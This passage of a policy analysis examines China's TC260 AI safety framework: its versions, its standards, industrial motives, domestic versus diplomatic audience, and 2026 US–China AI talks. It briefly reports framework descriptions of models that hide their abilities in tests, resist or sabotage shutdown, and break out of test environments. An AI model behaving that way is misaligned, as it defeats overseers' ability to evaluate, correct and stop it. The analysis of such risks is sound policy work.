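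In a published report, a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but rated it a medium-to-low governance priority because it considered the event unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. The think tank does not speak for TC260, but its report shows that a Chinese expert body can take the risk seriously enough to analyse it and still put other problems first. The report came before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

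### Does a place on the list show priority?

Sheehan and Singer ask how the Communist Party ranks the "nearly thirty risks" in version 2.0. They point out that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. They see the new material on weapons, open models and loss of control as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale risks.

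Other readers have been less careful. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, described self-replicating AI and AI help with weapons as "key safety concerns" of the Framework. It concluded that one of China's stated goals is to manage catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The post had some other evidence for this, since a 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. But "key" is the post's own word. Version 1.0 lists 26 risks without ranking them, so these two have the same formal status as "information cocoons", in which personalised feeds narrow what people see.

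The order of the lists does not indicate how serious TC260 considers each risk. Version 1.0 begins with poor explainability and 3.0 with hallucination, neither of which TC260 could plausibly fear more than nuclear weapons. The lists run from flaws in the technology to its uses and then to its effects on society. Loss of control came last in 2024 because the committee had classed it as a social effect, so the China Media Project's phrase "final flourish" makes too much of its position. Its move towards the front in 2026 shows that TC260 had started to treat some of this behaviour as a defect of existing models, not that the risk had become more important.

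Length is only slightly better evidence. TC260 must care about agents to write nine pages on them, but most of the risks it names would worry any company with valuable data. The grading system in version 2.0 is not conclusive either. According to SESEC, it has five levels, from low to extremely serious, and depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. These factors help a regulator compare a medical chatbot with a power grid controller, but they don't show whether the government worries more about biological weapons or political dissent.

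Specific detail can be better evidence of concern, though the frameworks' descriptions and instructions support different conclusions. The description of models that hide their abilities in tests is specific enough to show that someone involved in the drafting had followed the research. The CAC guided the work, so the regulator was evidently willing to have these findings in an official document.

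The instructions are vaguer. In version 1.0, TC260 called for registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but it gave no number. In version 2.0, it called for a safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measurement is still immature and that China's tests for frontier risks lag behind America's. In the Basic Requirements, by contrast, TC260 set minimum numbers of keywords for political risks and pass rates for a model's answers. This shows that the committee can write measurable rules, and it partly supports CSET's view that content control is the more urgent concern. The support is only partial because voluntary frameworks are usually vague and nobody yet has a reliable pass mark for loss of control.

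The best evidence that TC260 is really interested in frontier risks is how its documents changed between versions. It removed deception, self-replication and weapons from the Basic Requirements within three months of including them, but it has kept loss of control in the Framework for three editions. If the committee had only wanted the list to look complete, it could have reprinted its 2024 sentence on loss of control. Instead, it added a principle and then reported incidents.

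Xi Jinping has also raised the subject. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* called the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Two months later, TC260 used almost the same words in its principle on preventing loss of control. An official committee would be expected to repeat the leader's language, so the similarity reveals little about the drafters' own beliefs, but they were no longer alone in raising the topic. The DigiChina contributor doubted, however, that the leaders worry about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in the way foreign safety researchers do.

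TC260's concern about frontier risks may instead come from China's rivalry with the United States. The day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. In 3.0, TC260 similarly warned that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of power in cybersecurity. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI also discusses the new version in the context of this rivalry in a 23 September brief for AI Safety in China, *What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump*.

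The Party also has a domestic reason to worry about frontier risks. Sheehan and Singer observe that AI that escapes human control would also escape the Party's control. A government that censors chatbots because it fears losing its hold on information has a similar reason to fear AI that doesn't follow instructions. The Framework can therefore reflect concern about both frontier risks and political content, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

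## Do the frameworks lead to rules, or serve industry and diplomacy?

TC260 has turned parts of the Framework into standards, sometimes within months, but the parts on frontier risks have moved much more slowly. Some analysts attribute this to industrial policy. Others think the Party fears losing control of information more than it fears rogue AI. Sheehan and Singer have also asked whether the Framework is meant for Chinese officials at all, or mainly for foreigners.

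### From framework to standard

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System, a plan for putting the Framework into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes it as a map of 24 current and planned standards. The draft still addressed frontier risks, covering the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and announcing future standards on loss of control, alignment, agents and safety guardrails. Concordia's summary does not mention weapons of mass destruction, although version 1.0 had warned about them.

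TC260 proposed an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" to address loss of control, but Concordia could not tell whether anyone was working on it. Adding a title to a plan takes a committee almost no effort, so the proposal shows little more than an intention.

The standards on labelling AI-generated content got further. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 had finished some of them by October 2025, and those had taken effect. Labels help people recognise fake videos but don't address models that resist shutdown or explain how to make a nerve agent, so this progress isn't evidence of progress on frontier risks.

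Labelling is also a weak example of the Framework's influence. Sheehan and Singer credit the Framework with a "track record of driving the creation of domestic AI standards", but TC260 was working on labels before the Framework existed. Its October 2023 draft of the Basic Requirements referred companies to a practice guide on labelling. The Basic Requirements had become a draft national standard by May 2024, four months before version 1.0 of the Framework. In both cases the Framework placed existing work within a larger plan.

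Risk grading is a better example. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 in September 2025, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for categorising and grading AI risks. The idea came from the new version's grading system. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "a bit bureaucratic" but noted that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own rules.

Such a standard could still cover frontier risks, since a very capable model would score high on intelligence, one of the three factors. The other two, use and scale, are less helpful because a powerful new model still in testing may have no customers or application yet, so it would look harmless on both. But some of the incidents TC260 reported in 2026 involved models that broke out of test environments. A grading standard would miss such models unless intelligence alone could raise the grade. In version 3.0, a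 year after the call, TC260 still presented the grading as a set of principles in a three-page appendix.

In spring 2026 the committee published a 90-page report on AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the report identifies 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposes eight new standards. TC260 wants six of them within one to two years, starting with a basic security framework. They cover subjects such as testing, connections between agents and the classification of uses.

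Concordia found that the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also saw "some concern about loss of human control" in the proposed limits on autonomy and mechanisms for human intervention. The report therefore keeps frontier risks only in part, as safeguards that a company would want anyway. Concordia had recently joined WG9, so it was describing the work of its own committee, but it did not present the report as a plan against catastrophe.

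The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is planning AI standards too. It set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024 and published a draft plan the following March. Some of the planned standards concern frontier safety, including interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and agents. Concordia thought the ministry's target of two to three years was a promising sign. Outsiders can also use the target to check whether the ministry delivers on time.

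Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn voluntary guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. A comprehensive AI law looks distant. According to Concordia, two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that conditions were not ripe for one. Standards will therefore probably have to do much of what a law would. For frontier risks, the nearest thing to a binding rule is the mandatory agent standard that WG9 has discussed.

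### Standards as industrial policy

In the general principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". In its list of risks, the committee writes that "certain countries" use technology monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain, which could leave China without chips, software, tools or services.

Both points predate 2026. Version 1.0 gave priority to innovation and warned that other countries' export restrictions could interrupt supplies. The framework has therefore had industrial aims from the beginning, alongside its warnings about weapons and loss of control. China has since adopted controls of its own, which Concordia AI covered in a brief dated 29 October 2026.

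The supply-chain entry is the clearest case of industrial policy in the Framework. A chip shortage may hurt Chinese companies, but it does not make a model dangerous, and some Western readers would count slower development as a gain for safety. TC260 can list supply shortages alongside dangerous models because *anquan* covers both secure supplies and safe products.

The "first priority" is weaker evidence, because in the same sentence TC260 calls the prevention of AI risks the starting point and the goal of its work. Either half, quoted alone, would give a different impression of the document. The specific measures are more informative, and several of them favour companies. TC260 wants regulators to use "sandboxes", in which companies can try new products under supervision and some tolerance for mistakes. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft version 3.0, told China Central Television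 that this gives innovators room to make errors and correct them.

China's wider policy on standards is more openly meant to serve industry. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, a translation of the government's 2024 plan for AI standards, opens by stating that standards should drive technical progress, help enterprises grow, guide the upgrading of industry and safeguard "industrial security". The plan covers AI standards in general, while TC260 has the narrower job of safety and security, so these aims do not automatically apply to every TC260 document. But TC260's experts work within a system where standards are meant to help industry grow.

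Companies also help write the standards, as they did with the Basic Requirements. Their involvement brings in people who know how the models work and lets the companies resist expensive rules.

A recent regulation on AI companions shows how a draft can change before it becomes binding. The CAC and four other agencies published the final version in April 2026. Concordia reported that they had limited it to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and had replaced a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user has suicidal thoughts, with a softer duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies also added "promotion" to the title of a chapter on "service regulation". Yet they tightened the rules for children and banned virtual partners for minors. Industry won concessions on requirements that would have been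 hard to meet at scale, but it could not stop officials from imposing rules they felt strongly about.

The industrial reading explains well why the Framework is voluntary and why its instructions are often vague, but it explains the Framework's content less well. A committee that only wanted to help Chinese AI companies would have had little reason to publish a box about models that sabotage their own shutdown, since such reports could frighten customers and invite regulation.

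### Control against speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national competition, argues that Americans look for the wrong debate in China. In her account, Americans debate how to balance safety and speed, or how fast developers should advance when they cannot yet test or secure their models. The Chinese debate is about speed and control, because officials want AI to spread quickly through the economy but worry that it will weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order.

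Lee places the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control, and the MIIT and the state planning commission on the side of speed, though she admits that the division is rough. The latter two are central to a national plan that aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. She also describes a smaller community concerned with frontier risks, which includes academics and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but thinks it has far less authority than either side.

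Her main evidence is an essay that State Security Minister Chen Yixin published in September 2026. He named six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, which included fake videos of leaders that could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, closer monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

The essay is good evidence of what the security ministry wants, but its minister could be expected to start with political threats to the Party, since protecting the Party from them is the ministry's job. Lee's point about companies is stronger. A Chinese developer can lose its business over politically sensitive output but faces no comparable penalty for ignoring a catastrophe that may never happen, so a company with a limited safety budget will spend it on preventing politically sensitive output first.

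Her division fits TC260 less neatly. The CAC, on the control side, guides the committee, but Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory chairs WG9. A leading member of the frontier-risk community therefore has a formal position inside the control bureaucracy. The position gives him a say in which standards the committee drafts, but not the power to make law.

Control can also lead officials to underestimate the problem. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply switching it off, cutting internet access and detaining those responsible. TC260's experts, who reported models that resist shutdown, seem less confident that switching it off would work.

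Public silence is poor evidence of how many people in China share those doubts. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes the silence to "control, not consent". Experts who want stricter limits may say so in committees and private meetings, where foreign analysts cannot count them.

There is some evidence of a more serious effort. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in 2025 by Scott Singer of Carnegie with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, cites safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. They closely follow those that international developers made at the Seoul AI summit. The Shanghai laboratory has published a detailed process for managing frontier risks and has tested models against it. In February 2025, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart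 to foreign AI safety institutes. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

The same article gives reasons for caution. DeepSeek signed the first round of company commitments but not the second, and no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul promises. The new association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Singer and his co-authors concluded that frontier safety comes second to development and economic growth. They are more hopeful than Lee about the frontier-risk community's direction but largely agree with her about how much power it has.

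A later sign points the other way. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with its own goals that threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the warning as its own view rather than a change in policy. Still, the warning shows that the subject has reached Party readers well beyond Lee's small community of specialists.

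### Who is the Framework for?

Sheehan and Singer think the right way to read the Framework depends a good deal on its intended audience. If TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, they argue, people should read it primarily as diplomacy. They think a text written for a domestic audience would be much more likely to reflect real Chinese thinking and show which standards are coming.

Sheehan and Singer found evidence of both in version 2.0. TC260 wrote that it had created version 1.0 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal from 2023, and to promote agreement among governments. Sheehan and Singer also pointed to the official English translations and to calls for countries to share information about AI threats.

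But TC260 released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week, which Sheehan and Singer call "a thoroughly domestic event". At the United Nations General Assembly the following week, China announced a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. Based on this timing and the Framework's record of producing standards, Sheehan and Singer conclude that it is mainly domestic. They think it lets China lead by example abroad but does not lay the groundwork for any particular agreement.

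Their conclusion is probably right, but the record of producing standards supports it less than they suggest, since some of that work came first. The reference to the Initiative is also weak evidence of a foreign audience. The 2024 plan for AI industry standards cites the same Initiative, and hardly anyone would say that plan was aimed at foreigners. Chinese agencies seem to cite it routinely.

Chinese commentary on version 1.0 offers some further support. Concordia found four Chinese-language articles, in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body, in which experts explained the Framework to Chinese professionals. The one from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs TC260's secretariat, emphasised the standards needed to carry out the Framework. Another, from a national laboratory, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's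 warnings.

Version 3.0 looks somewhat more international. TC260 added support for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It also called for a global governance framework with broad agreement. But TC260 again released the document at the opening of cybersecurity week, as Xinhua reported, and nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version are guidelines for people who develop, deploy, run or use AI, which would be of little use to a diplomat.

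For comparison, the China AI Safety and Development Association looks roughly like a project for foreigners. Its founders launched it in Paris, and its main public voice is a former vice foreign minister.

A warning written for a domestic audience can still be insincere, because Chinese officials also write to please their superiors. We can use the test to identify whom TC260 wants to guide, but not to judge how much the leadership cares about each risk.

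### The 2026 talks with the United States

Sheehan and Singer reached their conclusion in October 2025, when Washington and Beijing had no official talks on AI. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue. Concordia AI said in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) that the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze.

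The first dialogue took place in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). By the end of the visit, the two countries had agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lee notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

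The two governments described the deal in different words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the English announcement from China's state news agency, describes a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". Roytburg explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. American readers could think that China had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than humans, when China's announcement mentions only the risks and benefits of AI.

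The timing and text of version 3.0 are weak evidence that TC260 wrote it for Xi's summit in the United States. TC260 released it nine days before Xi arrived, but every version has come out in September. TC260's preferred forum in the text is China's new international organisation, which the United States has not joined. The complaint about export controls matches one of Xi's main requests at the summit, looser American controls on chips, but TC260 had been making that complaint for two years.

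Some passages, such as those on catastrophic risks and human control, may still have been meant partly for readers in Washington. Xi also spoke of human control at the White House. The incident channel could make TC260's domestic work more useful abroad. Before two governments can report AI incidents to each other, they have to decide what counts as one. TC260's emergency response guide offers a starting point, though it would need additions on frontier risks.

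Later meetings added little detail. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "joint guardrails". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary on one specific point, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Military decisions fall outside TC260's work on commercial AI.

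Before one of the Trump–Xi summits, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on export controls. Even if he is right about the negotiators, the engineers and officials who write China's domestic standards may still mean what they write.

The talks therefore change Carnegie's conclusion only a little. They make it more likely that TC260 wrote a few passages of version 3.0 with foreign governments in mind, but most of the document still addresses Chinese companies and regulators. A joint US–China text that adopted the Framework's risk categories or grades would be stronger evidence of a diplomatic purpose, but none of the agreements announced by late November did so.
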